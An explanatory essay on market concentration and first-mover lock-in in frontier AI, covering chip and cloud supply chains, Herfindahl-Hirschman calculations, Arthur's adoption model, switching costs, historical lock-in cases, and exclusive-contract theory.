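# First-mover lock-in and market concentration in frontier AI compute and model access

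## The AI supply chain and what it means for a market to be concentrated

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. Building and running one takes specialised chips, large data centres and a great deal of money, and at several stages only one or a few companies can supply what the next stage needs. Some of these companies hold their position partly because they entered early, which economists call a first-mover advantage. Lock-in occurs when buyers stay with a supplier because switching would cost more than they would gain from a better alternative. A market is concentrated when a few suppliers account for most of it.

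These ideas are old, but three cases have made them pressing for AI. Microsoft held an exclusive licence to the models of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Nvidia, an American chip designer, took an early lead in the chips that do AI calculations. For a time, the US Defense Department's classified networks had only one AI model. Rivals have since gained ground in all three cases. Governments have a stake in how much ground rivals gain, because a state can more easily decide who gets advanced chips, or who may use the strongest models, when there are few suppliers.

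### From chip-making machines to applications

The supply chain for compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models, starts with the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet scanners that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA as leading suppliers of the equipment that deposits, etches, cleans and inspects a chip's layers. All five companies sell machines to chip factories, chiefly those of TSMC in Taiwan.

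Nvidia and its competitor AMD design accelerators, which are chips built or adapted for AI calculations, using software licensed from a few specialist firms. They pay TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, to manufacture them. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which it sells as hardware, though it needs a government export licence to ship them to some foreign buyers.

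Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design accelerators, called TPU, Trainium and Maia respectively. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US antitrust agencies, found in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that outsiders could not buy these chips and could only rent time on them through the designer's own cloud service. This may be changing. By October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had TPU equipment on five-year terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

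Most accelerators end up in the data centres of hyperscalers, the largest operators, which in the United States are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Several of them rent out this capacity as cloud services. Small customers pay for what they use, while larger ones commit to several years of spending in return for a discount. FTC staff found Google advertising around 56 per cent off certain GPU offerings for a three-year commitment. The biggest AI developers agree to a minimum payment that they owe whether or not they use the machines. *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft on such terms.

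In the three partnerships that the FTC staff studied (Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic), the cloud company also invested in the developer, which agreed to spend a large part of the investment on that company's cloud. One cloud company saw little risk in this, noting in an internal document that it could resell the data-centre capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

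Contracts tie AI developers to their cloud providers far more tightly than they tie customers to the developers. Businesses mostly pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes, while individuals can take a monthly subscription (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). Anthropic's customers "can walk at any time" (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). By contrast, Reuters reported that about 80 per cent of the $518 billion or more that Anthropic expected to spend over a decade was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026).

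The chain ends with applications. Model developers make some of these, such as ChatGPT. Other firms build applications on a developer's model and often fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI's models on proprietary legal data and now sell assistants to lawyers.

The word "chain" is a simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of some 4,500 organisations, many of which are suppliers in one relationship and customers in another. Loops are common. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic, rents it chips, resells its models and trains competing ones, and Anthropic's stock-market filing describes its cloud partners as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".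 The map is densest around the big model developers because the search began with 36 of them, and it omits private deals.

### Ways to hold a model

A trained model consists of its weights, the billions or trillions of learned numbers that determine its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough accelerators can run the model, so how much control the owner keeps depends on how users get access to it.

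| Form of access | Who runs the model | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the weights | The developer, on its own or rented chips | Change, sell, share or withdraw the model |
| Licence to the weights | The licensee | Enforce the licence terms; it has no switch to turn the copy off |
| Sale through a cloud's catalogue | The cloud company, for its customers | Withdraw the model, as far as its contract with the cloud allows |
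| Access through the developer's own interface (API) | The developer, on servers it controls | Set limits, raise prices or cut off a customer |

An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. At the other extreme is an exclusive licence, in which the owner promises one licensee that nobody else will get the same right. The scope of that right varies. For example, a licensee may have the sole right to resell a model through a cloud while the developer still sells it through its own API.

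Cloud platforms have become a main sales channel for AI models. Amazon sells them through a catalogue called Bedrock, and Microsoft and Google have their own catalogues. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the developer. Such sales brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. They also involve the cloud company in decisions about who gets access. Cen and colleagues' data include a report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models under a licence from Microsoft's cloud. Some cloud companies also negotiate for parity with the developer's own API. FTC staff found that in at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model on its own API before launching it on its partner's cloud.

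### Five positions that look alike

The terms "first mover", "exclusive licensee", "sole supplier", "dominant firm" and "monopolist" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. A first mover is a firm that entered a market before its rivals, and it may have lost most of its customers since. An exclusive licensee holds a right under a contract. A sole supplier is the only firm supplying a buyer, whether or not a contract makes it exclusive.

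A company can be a sole supplier without having an exclusive contract, and vice versa. ASML is the sole supplier of extreme-ultraviolet scanners because nobody else has managed to build one, though any company with the skill would be free to try. A cloud company with an exclusive licence to one developer's models may still face many rivals selling comparable models from other developers, so its licence is worth only as much as the difference between that model and the next best. Rivals also face different obstacles in the two cases. A contract can expire or the parties can renegotiate it, but a sole supplier without a contract loses its position only when another company learns to do the work or the buyer approves a second source.

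A dominant firm has power over its market. The US antitrust agencies look for lasting market power, which according to PYMNTS (2024) requires barriers to entry as well as a market share above 30 per cent. In the strict sense, a monopolist is the only seller in its market, and its buyers have no close substitute. Courts and lawyers use the word more loosely, for a firm that can keep prices high even though other firms make some of the sales.

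### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. Take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with a single firm scores 100², or 10,000, and one with very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. The Justice Department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) uses the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which scores 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600.

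The score is easier to picture as the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, which is 10,000 divided by the score. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, so the market in the example, at 2,600, is about as concentrated as one with 3.8 equal firms.

US agencies call a market moderately concentrated from 1,000 to 1,800 and highly concentrated above that. The 1,800 line lies between the scores for five equal firms (2,000) and six (1,667). The agencies set it in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. Its legal role is in merger cases. If firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab. Under the Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume a merger unlawful if it adds more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a firm with a share over 30 per cent. The companies can rebut the presumption.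 No rule makes a score above 1,800 unlawful in itself, and the merger test does not apply to a firm that reaches 90 per cent by selling better chips.

Markets that a buyer would find quite different can also have nearly the same score. A market with one firm at 50 per cent and fifty firms at 1 per cent scores 2,550, while a market with four equal firms scores 2,500. Sources also often group small firms together as "others", which hides their individual shares. Akimitsu leaves out the square of that group's share, so the result is a lower bound. If two firms hold 40 and 30 per cent and "others" hold the remaining 30, the score is about 2,500 if the others are all tiny and 3,400 if they are a single company.

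The index also does not measure how much harm a supplier could do. Akimitsu points out that the effect of an input's price on the cost of the final product depends on the input's share of that cost. When an input makes up 1 per cent of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds about 1 per cent to the total. But if the only supplier of an essential input stops delivering, the chip cannot be made, however small the input's share of the cost.

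### Where the market ends, and what to count

Market shares depend on how the market is defined, and that choice can determine whether the market appears concentrated. Antitrust agencies often define markets with the hypothetical monopolist test, which the Justice Department's *Market Definition* explains. Under this test, a proposed market is too narrow if a single company controlling every product in it could not profitably raise the price of at least one of them, often by 5 per cent, because too many buyers would switch to products outside the market. Open-weight models make the test hard to apply to AI. If a 5 per cent rise in the price of all closed frontier models would send enough customers to open-weight models to make the rise unprofitable, the open-weight models belong in the market, and every closed developer's share shrinks.

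Several valid markets can exist at once, one inside another. Where a supplier negotiates prices with each customer, the market can be as narrow as a single customer, so a firm with a modest share of all AI sales might be the only choice for one government network. Merging companies have good reason to argue for a broader market, in which their shares are smaller. *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines* criticises the agencies for giving the monopolist test a smaller role in 2023, because a lower threshold is useless until a court accepts a market to apply it to.

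Akimitsu argues that the problem hardly arises in the AI supply chain, because buyers have no substitute for any layer. That is convincing for ASML's scanners but less so for accelerators, where a developer can choose between buying a GPU and renting a TPU. Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

The unit of measurement matters as much. Suppose firm A makes a million accelerators at $30,000 each and firm B makes a million at $10,000, and each of A's chips does twice the work of one of B's. Each firm has half the market by units, for an HHI of 5,000. A has 75 per cent by revenue, for an HHI of 6,250. A has two-thirds by computing power, which analysts often express as a number of Nvidia H100 chips (H100-equivalents), for an HHI of about 5,556. Now suppose B keeps all its chips for its own data centres, as a hyperscaler might. A then has 100 per cent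 of chip sales and the HHI is 10,000, although the world's stock of compute has not changed.

The Justice Department's *Calculating Market Shares and Concentration* allows several measures of market share. Revenue is often the most practical, but unit sales can suit a market where a low-priced product replaces an expensive one, and capacity suits similar goods whose makers can expand output quickly. What a firm makes for its own use counts toward its share to the extent that it reflects the firm's competitive significance. For AI chips, that depends on whether a hyperscaler's own accelerators give other buyers an alternative or only reduce what the hyperscaler itself buys from Nvidia.

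### Concentration and lock-in

Concentration describes the state of a market at one moment, and lock-in is one reason that state may last. Either can exist without the other. Ten cloud companies with a tenth of the market each would score only 1,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but if every customer had signed a ten-year contract, none could leave. A developer with 70 per cent of sales would push the index to at least 4,900, but if its customers paid by the token and could easily move their work, it might lose them as soon as a better model appeared. It might also keep its share for years without lock-in by continuing to offer better models than its rivals.

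The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, similarly distinguishes how concentrated AI markets are now from whether they will stay contestable, meaning open to challenge. It describes the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most AI products, as highly oligopolistic, but finds that a model stays among the best offers for its price for only a few months. It worries that firms that own the chips, the cloud and the applications will later bundle them together and raise the cost of switching.

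Telling the two apart requires evidence from when buyers choose a supplier. Where contracts are long or switching is costly, the Justice Department suggests counting revenue from recently acquired customers. A cloud company whose contracts run to 2036 could keep a large share of total revenue for years after it stopped winning new business, and only its share of revenue from recently acquired customers would show the change.

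## How an early lead reinforces itself

A firm that won its market share by arriving early will keep it against a better rival only if being ahead makes it easier to stay ahead. This happens under what economists call increasing returns, where each new buyer makes the product cheaper to supply or more useful to the next buyer. Many industries work the other way. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as it spreads because suitable dam sites run out. In such a market, an early lead tends to shrink on its own.

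### Where increasing returns come from

The simplest way an early lead reinforces itself is by spreading a large fixed cost over more users. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Gemini Ultra, Google's leading model of 2023. That is $130 per subscriber with a million subscribers, but $1.30 with a hundred million. A rival with an equally good model and a hundredth of the users has to charge more or lose money. The developer can also spread the cost over many products, because one model can draft letters, check code and plan holidays. Spending on compute for the largest models has roughly tripled every year, which reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. The market has been growing too, and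 Korinek and Vipra leave open whether it or the spending will grow faster.

A producer's costs may also fall as it gains experience, which economists call learning by doing. If each doubling of total past output cuts unit cost by 20 per cent, a firm that has produced eight times as much as its rival is three doublings ahead, and its unit cost is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, of the rival's. Korinek and Vipra describe a version peculiar to AI, in which a developer uses its best internal model to help build the next one, so a developer with better models can also improve them faster. By late 2024, AI was writing more than a quarter of Google's new code. This feedback helps the leader only to the extent that its internal models are better than those its rivals have or can buy.

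Customers also adapt to the products they use. Programmers write for one company's chips (the usual example in AI is CUDA, Nvidia's programming software), office staff get used to one assistant, and companies build their tests and procedures around one model. Switching gets harder the more customers use a product, even if the supplier does nothing to lock them in.

Users' questions, corrections and choices can also become training data, so a popular model may improve faster than an unpopular one. Korinek and Vipra accept that this happens but do not think it is the main source of better models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that if data has diminishing returns, a lagging firm can gain more from extra data than the leader.

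Finally, an early firm can take scarce inputs such as chips, data-centre space and experienced researchers before others bid for them, and can sometimes reserve them by exclusive contract. Text from the web has also become scarce. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 per cent of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, so a developer that copied those sites earlier has text that a newcomer must license or do without. Being first matters less for inputs that money can still buy. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has bought access to such inputs through long-term commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

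Network effects strongly reinforced early leads among social networks, but they are weak in frontier AI. A network effect arises when users benefit directly from one another. *Path Dependence*, an overview of this literature, gives the example of a railway that gains from using the same track gauge as its neighbours. A ChatGPT user gains little when a stranger signs up.

### Arthur's model of adoption

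W. Brian Arthur, then an economist at Stanford, gave the standard account of how such advantages add up. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, lets two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, each when its old machine wears out. Each must choose at once and then keep its choice. Half of them, the R-buyers, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-buyers, prefer B. They arrive in random order. The value of each technology to a buyer depends on the buyer's taste and on how many others have already adopted it:

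| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-buyer | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S-buyer | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of past adopters, r and s are the gains in value per adoption, a_R is larger than b_R, and b_S is larger than a_S. An S-buyer gives up its favourite when A has become worth more to it:

a_S + s × n_A > b_S + s × n_B

Moving the terms around gives

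n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s

The lead that A needs is the S-buyer's preference gap divided by the gain per adoption.

Suppose an S-buyer values B at $400 and A at $300 before anyone has adopted either, and each adoption of a product adds $8 to its value. If A leads by 12 adoptions, its lead is worth $96, which is less than the $100 gap, so the S-buyer still chooses B. If A leads by 13, its lead is worth $104, and the S-buyer chooses A. From then on, both kinds of buyer choose A, and each purchase lengthens its lead. If R-buyers' tastes are the mirror image, B wins in the same way once it leads by 13.

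Until then the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. It is certain to reach 13 in one direction or the other, on average after 13², or 169, buyers. If each adoption added only $3, the lead needed would be 34 and the average wait 1,156 buyers, so weaker increasing returns can leave a contest open much longer.

A's chance of winning is the sum of 13 and its current lead, divided by 26. That is 50 per cent from an even start, 69 per cent with a lead of five and 88 per cent with a lead of ten. If 55 per cent of buyers favour A instead of half, its chance from an even start rises to 93 per cent under the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*. An observer who knew everybody's tastes could therefore be sure that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one.

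The winning technology need not be the better one in the long run, and small government measures to help the loser won't work. When A is 30 ahead, an S-buyer gets $140 more from A than from B, so a $50 subsidy for B doesn't change any buyer's choice. Under diminishing returns, where r and s are negative, buyers move towards whichever technology is behind, and the two share the market.

Some of the assumptions in Arthur's model fit AI badly. His buyers choose once, while most customers of AI models pay by the token and can choose again the next day. He also assumes that the gains from adoption never level off, and notes that if they do, both technologies can survive. When chips are scarce, returns can even diminish, because new customers make the service worse for the others. In the pricing model of *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a provider's price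 includes a congestion charge that rises steeply as demand nears the capacity of its machines. Arthur's model fits better where a choice lasts for years, as with the design of a data centre or a large body of software.

Arthur also assumed that nobody owns either technology. An owner would have a reason to pay for an early lead. In the example above, the supplier of A could win 13 S-buyers in a row by paying the first a little over $100, the next a little over $92, and so on down to just over $4. This would cost about $676 in total, and every later buyer would then choose A without payment. The supplier of B can make the same calculation, so both may spend heavily on early customers.

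### Cheap first, dearer later

Paul Klemperer, an economist at Oxford, worked out how the cost of changing supplier affects prices, beginning with *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987). Suppose two identical suppliers each spend $10 per customer per year, and each customer would lose $4 by switching after the first year. In the second year, a rival can't charge less than $10 without losing money, so the existing supplier can charge up to $14 and keep the customer. Each customer won in the first year is therefore worth $4 in later profit. Both suppliers know this, so competition for new customers drives the first-year price down to $6, and the customer then pays $14 in the second year.

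Over the two years that comes to $20, which is what the service cost to provide, so in the simplest case the later mark-up does no harm. Farrell and Klemperer's survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) explains why real markets often do worse. Suppliers rarely commit to future prices, and customers may not foresee the increase. A supplier that must charge all customers the same price has to choose between earning more from existing customers and attracting new ones. The more locked-in customers it has, the more revenue it loses by cutting its price. A large incumbent may therefore keep its price up and leave new customers to smaller rivals. In this way, switching costs can make it easier to enter a growing market on a small scale, but much harder to win over the leader's existing customers.

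The early part of this pattern is visible in AI. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92 per cent in the 20 months after it released GPT-4, and that many observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their running costs. But an ordinary price war between close substitutes would look the same. Raising prices for existing customers while still offering low prices to new ones would be much stronger evidence of lock-in.

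### Typewriters and reactors

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example of lock-in, and economists have argued about it for forty years. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged his typewriter's keys so that the type bars would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. Its lead was small, since the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Competitors soon sold machines that could not jam, some with more sensible keyboards.

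Touch typing arrived late in the 1880s, and its inventors taught it on Remington's QWERTY layout. David names three conditions that then locked QWERTY in. Typists' training had to match the keyboards they used. The layout became cheaper to use as more typists learned it, because employers could hire them easily. And manufacturers could change their keys at little cost, but typists could not readily unlearn a skill. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option. David thinks the industry settled on the wrong system. His chief evidence is a US Navy experiment from the 1940s, which suggested that retraining typists on the layout August Dvorak patented in 1932 would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

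The evidence that QWERTY is inferior is weak. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually nothing to support the claim. Dvorak apparently helped to oversee the Navy study, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, and typists who retrain on any layout tend to get faster. A government test in 1956 found no advantage for Dvorak's design, but his supporters distrust it and fault Liebowitz and Margolis for leaving out facts about Earl Strong, who ran it. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and calls the layout and its foreign variants highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan also found no case of a market stuck with the worse product in laboratory experiments described in Jane Takes On History's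 *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

The critics have the stronger argument about whether Dvorak's layout was better than QWERTY, but they have not shown that the market was free to switch. Even if Dvorak's layout had been somewhat better, typists trained on QWERTY and employers with QWERTY machines would still have had reason to keep using QWERTY. The keyboard is a poor precedent, however, for a company that hopes to profit from lock-in, because nobody owned the layout. Remington's competitors copied it, and typists could use their skill on any maker's machine, so manufacturers still had to compete.

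Nuclear power is a case with larger stakes and a government among the buyers. Most power reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to cool the core and slow the neutrons. Cowan (1990) reports that light water was considered inferior to other designs and attributes its dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early for submarines and spent heavily on developing it. By the time other designs were ready for civilian use, light water had a long head start. In the terms of Arthur's model, the Navy made the first dozen adoptions, even though it had no interest in the civilian market.

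Sellers then extended the lead. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse offered complete light-water plants at a fixed price, and the US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) credits these offers with winning both companies their first full-scale commercial orders. A fixed price moves the risk of cost overruns from the electricity company to the builder, so it works much like the payments to early buyers in the example above. Fast-growing demand for electricity and a federal demonstration programme also helped.

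Cowan's account explains how a lead formed better than the keyboard story does, because the Navy's purchases were large and came before a civilian market existed. The claim about quality is harder to settle because technologies improve through learning by doing, so nobody can know what the alternatives would have cost after the same amount of development. Lock-in was also incomplete, as Britain built gas-cooled reactors and Canada built heavy-water ones with backing from their own governments.

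### What going first costs

Britain's early lead in railways eventually worked against it. Its narrow gauge and small wagons suited the traffic of the time, but it was stuck with both when German and American lines were carrying far bigger loads. The economist Thorstein Veblen wrote in 1915 of the penalties of taking the lead.

*First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery's survey of the evidence from business, covers the penalties of moving first as well as the benefits. Imitators can copy a product for less than the pioneer spent, hire the pioneer's staff and sell to customers it has already taught to want the product. They can also wait to see which design works and whether anybody will pay for it. When the technology or customers' needs change, the pioneer may be slow to adapt because it has money and habits invested in the old way.

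Nearly all of this has happened in AI. Researchers at Google invented and published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI built the first hugely popular product with it, and Korinek and Vipra describe Google as caught by surprise. OpenAI was then in the same position. Its researchers had published scaling laws in 2020, which predict how much a model improves with more compute, so later entrants could invest with less risk. Within 17 months of its founding by Elon Musk in March 2023, xAI had a model among the top three in a ranking based on users' blind votes between pairs of answers.

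In Zhang and Zhang's model, customers care how good an AI model is compared with its rivals, so when the field advances rapidly, even a leading developer loses value if it stands still. With the figures they chose, an AI model would lose nearly 30 per cent of its economic value each year from this cause alone if its developer stopped innovating.

### Lock-in to AI models

OpenAI had a large early lead. Korinek and Vipra put its share of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023 at 39 per cent and Microsoft's at 30 per cent. Because Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, the GPT-4 family had a combined share of 69 per cent. Google was next with 7 per cent. These shares put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 2,470 or more if Microsoft and OpenAI count as separate suppliers, and above 4,800 if they count as one.

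By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4, and several had released their weights. OpenAI's lead in quality had lasted little more than a year, but it was still well ahead in users and revenue, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its having been first. Economies of scale alone would not explain why its lead in customers lasted longer, since they should help a developer with better models as much as one with more users, so habit is a likelier reason.

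Korinek and Vipra still see a risk of market concentration. Search engines and social networks also went through years of costly competition before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. In 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google made deals to hire much of the staff of the smaller developers Inflection, Adept and Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra read these deals partly as a sign that the rising cost of training was already reducing the number of competitors. The OECD found that a model stays among the best offers for only a few months, which suggests that no developer has turned scale into a lasting lead in quality. But the market could still end up with three or four developers that overtake one another while nobody else can afford to compete.

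#### When experience ties a customer

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) models the lock-in that comes from learning to use a product. A developer sells access to its model to a company that builds an application on it. In the next period, a second developer enters with an equally capable model at a low price. By then, the application company has learned to adapt the first model, which makes that model cheaper to keep. But the first developer may also have published tools and technical details that make any model easier to adapt, including the rival's.

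Once the two developers charge the same price, the application company stays if

k × Q ≥ η

Here Q is how much the customer used the first model, k is how much each unit of use lowers the cost of adapting that model again, and η measures how open the first developer was. Experience with one supplier has to be worth at least as much as the knowledge the customer can transfer to another.

The developer can respond in three ways. It can charge a high price, be fully open and let the customer go, which the paper calls Harvest. It can charge a high price but withhold information to keep the customer (Defend). Or it can charge a low price to encourage use, which builds up enough experience to keep the customer with more openness than under Defend (Dominate). In one of the paper's numerical examples, full openness is 0.55, and the developer keeps its customer only if openness is at most about 0.32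 at the high price or 0.38 at the low one. Its profits over the two periods are about 25 for Harvest, 36 for Defend and 26 for Dominate, so it chooses Defend. When k is small enough, the developer earns more by letting the customer go, so it chooses Harvest.

In Klemperer's model, tied customers pay more in the second year. In this paper's model, a developer that defends its customer charges the high price first and the low one afterwards, because the paper deliberately assumes a learning effect too weak to let the developer charge more than the entrant. Lock-in in this model determines who gets the customer at the market price, but it does not let the winner charge more.

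The strength of the effect remains unknown. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring k by giving teams different amounts of practice with one model and then comparing their costs on new tasks. Their main model assumes that the two developers' products are equally capable and that none of the customer's experience carries over. Both assumptions are in doubt, because the ranking of AI models changes every few months and companies build products, such as the programming tool Cursor, that work with models from several developers. In a version of their model where some experience carries over, the first developer finds it harder to keep its customer.

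Developers have changed how open they are. Meta, which had given away the weights of its Llama models through 2025, released Muse Spark in 2026 without them. OpenAI moved the other way in August 2025 and published the weights of two models while keeping its best ones closed. Both moves fit the theory, but they also have simpler explanations. For example, a developer may give away a weak model because nobody would pay for it, and Korinek and Vipra offer that explanation for Meta's original decision.

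#### The data threshold

Zhang and Zhang ask whether data from users could push a market all the way to monopoly. In their model a better AI attracts more customers, whose use yields data that improves it further, while old data gradually loses its value. They conclude that several equal developers can coexist if data accumulates slowly relative to its decay, and that above a certain threshold any small advantage grows until one firm has everything. The stated condition for the second outcome is

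[ηQ / (μD)] × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ₂

The first bracket compares the inflow of new data, ηQ, with the loss of old data, μD. The second term is how strongly customers respond to quality when there are N developers, and the third is how much data adds to quality. The right side is the speed at which a lagging model loses value.

The paper's threshold for market tipping is inconsistent with the rest of its model. The paper applies the threshold in a steady state, where new data exactly replaces old data, so the first bracket equals one and the rate of data collection drops out of the condition. The baseline values then give 2.5 × 0.75 × 1.3 × 0.65, or about 1.6, on the left and 0.6 on the right. The market should therefore already be tipping, but the paper describes the baseline as stable. It also treats the value that lagging models lose as a force that keeps the market stable, although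 elsewhere the same loss drives laggards out.

User data would concentrate the market if it greatly improved models and rivals had no substitute for it. So far, the evidence is against both conditions. Developers generate much of their training data synthetically or buy it, and many firms caught up with GPT-4 despite having far fewer users than OpenAI.

#### Customers who use several models

The clearest evidence about business customers is a May 2025 survey of 323 business leaders, summarised in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?* Nearly 90 per cent said their organisations used generative AI, and most of these used several products at once, which economists call multi-homing. Common combinations included ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and Gemini. The researchers suggest that some companies do this on purpose to avoid costly early lock-in.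 They also expect AI to resist tipping towards a single supplier, because its users do not form a network and because each query costs the supplier money, which makes it hard for an incumbent to shut out rivals with a free product.

Multi-homing undercuts both Arthur's assumption that adopters make a single permanent choice and the two-period model's assumption that the customer picks one supplier. A company that already has accounts, contracts and trained staff for three models has done most of the work needed to switch among them. The survey is therefore stronger evidence against lock-in than a market share would be.

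The survey still overstates how independent the customers were. Copilot ran largely on OpenAI's models, so a company that used both ChatGPT and Copilot was relying mostly on one developer. Three of the study's four authors work at Charles River Associates, an economic consultancy, and the survey dates from when most companies had only begun to experiment. Rebuilding a product that depends on one model is harder than trying four assistants in an office, and the number of models a company uses does not show how much of its work could move to another.

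## How exclusive contracts keep rivals out, and why they end

A company with accounts at three AI developers can easily drop any one of them unless a contract prevents it. An exclusive contract can bind the owner, as in an exclusive licence, or the buyer, who promises not to buy from anyone else. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) gives examples of conduct that American judges treated as attempts to shut out competitors. The aluminium maker Alcoa had electricity companies promise not to supply its rivals, and a newspaper, the *Lorain Journal*, refused advertisements from businesses that dealt with its competitor.

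### The Chicago argument

Scholars associated with the University of Chicago doubted that exclusive contracts could be profitable if their only purpose was to exclude rivals. Aaron Director and Edward Levi made the argument in 1956, and Richard Posner and Robert Bork developed it in the 1970s.

Suppose a buyer would gain $4 from the arrival of a second supplier, because competition would push the price down to cost. The existing supplier earns $3 from this buyer at the monopoly price. The other $1 is lost because the buyer purchases less at that price, and neither side gains from the purchases it gives up. The buyer won't sign an exclusive contract for less than $4, and the supplier would lose money by paying more than $3, so they make no deal.

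If a buyer signs an exclusive contract, the contract must create some other benefit that the buyer and seller can share, such as lower costs. Posner and Bork concluded that courts should ignore contracts that appear to exclude competitors.

The argument assumes that the buyer bears the whole loss from exclusion. *Robust Exclusion Through Loyalty Discounts* explains that many later models reach a different conclusion because part of the loss falls on a third party, so the buyer accepts a payment smaller than the total loss. The third party is the new competitor in one well-known model and the other buyers in another.

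### Making the entrant pay

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in 1987 how a buyer and a supplier can profit together at an entrant's expense. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of lecture notes, works through their model with numbers. A single buyer wants one unit of a good and values it at 1. The incumbent supplier can make the unit for 1/2. A competitor may enter later, with a cost that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The buyer and the incumbent can't observe that cost when they sign a contract.

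Without a contract, an entrant with a cost below 1/2 wins the sale at a price of 1/2, the lowest price the incumbent could match. This happens half the time and gives the buyer a gain of 1/2. Otherwise the incumbent charges 1 and the buyer gains nothing, so the buyer's expected gain is 1/4. The incumbent's expected profit is also 1/4, since it earns 1/2 half the time.

Now the incumbent offers a contract before anyone knows whether a competitor will appear. Under it, the buyer pays 3/4 for the unit, or 1/2 in damages if it buys elsewhere.

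1. The buyer accepts, because a price of 3/4 guarantees it a gain of 1/4, which is what it expected without the contract.
2. An entrant must now charge 1/4 or less, because the buyer will also owe 1/2 in damages and won't pay more than 3/4 in total.
3. Only an entrant with a cost below 1/4 can do that, so the chance of entry falls from 1/2 to 1/4.
4. The incumbent collects 1/2 in damages a quarter of the time. The rest of the time it sells the unit and earns 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. Its expected profit is 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 5/16, up from 1/4.

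In thirty-seconds, the expected gains are as follows:

| | No contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 8/32 | 8/32 |
| Incumbent | 8/32 | 10/32 |
| Entrant | 4/32 | 1/32 |
| Total | 20/32 | 19/32 |

The entrant loses 3/32, of which the incumbent gets 2/32. The other 1/32 is wasted because the damages keep the entrant out when its cost is between 1/4 and 1/2, even though it could make the unit more cheaply than the incumbent.

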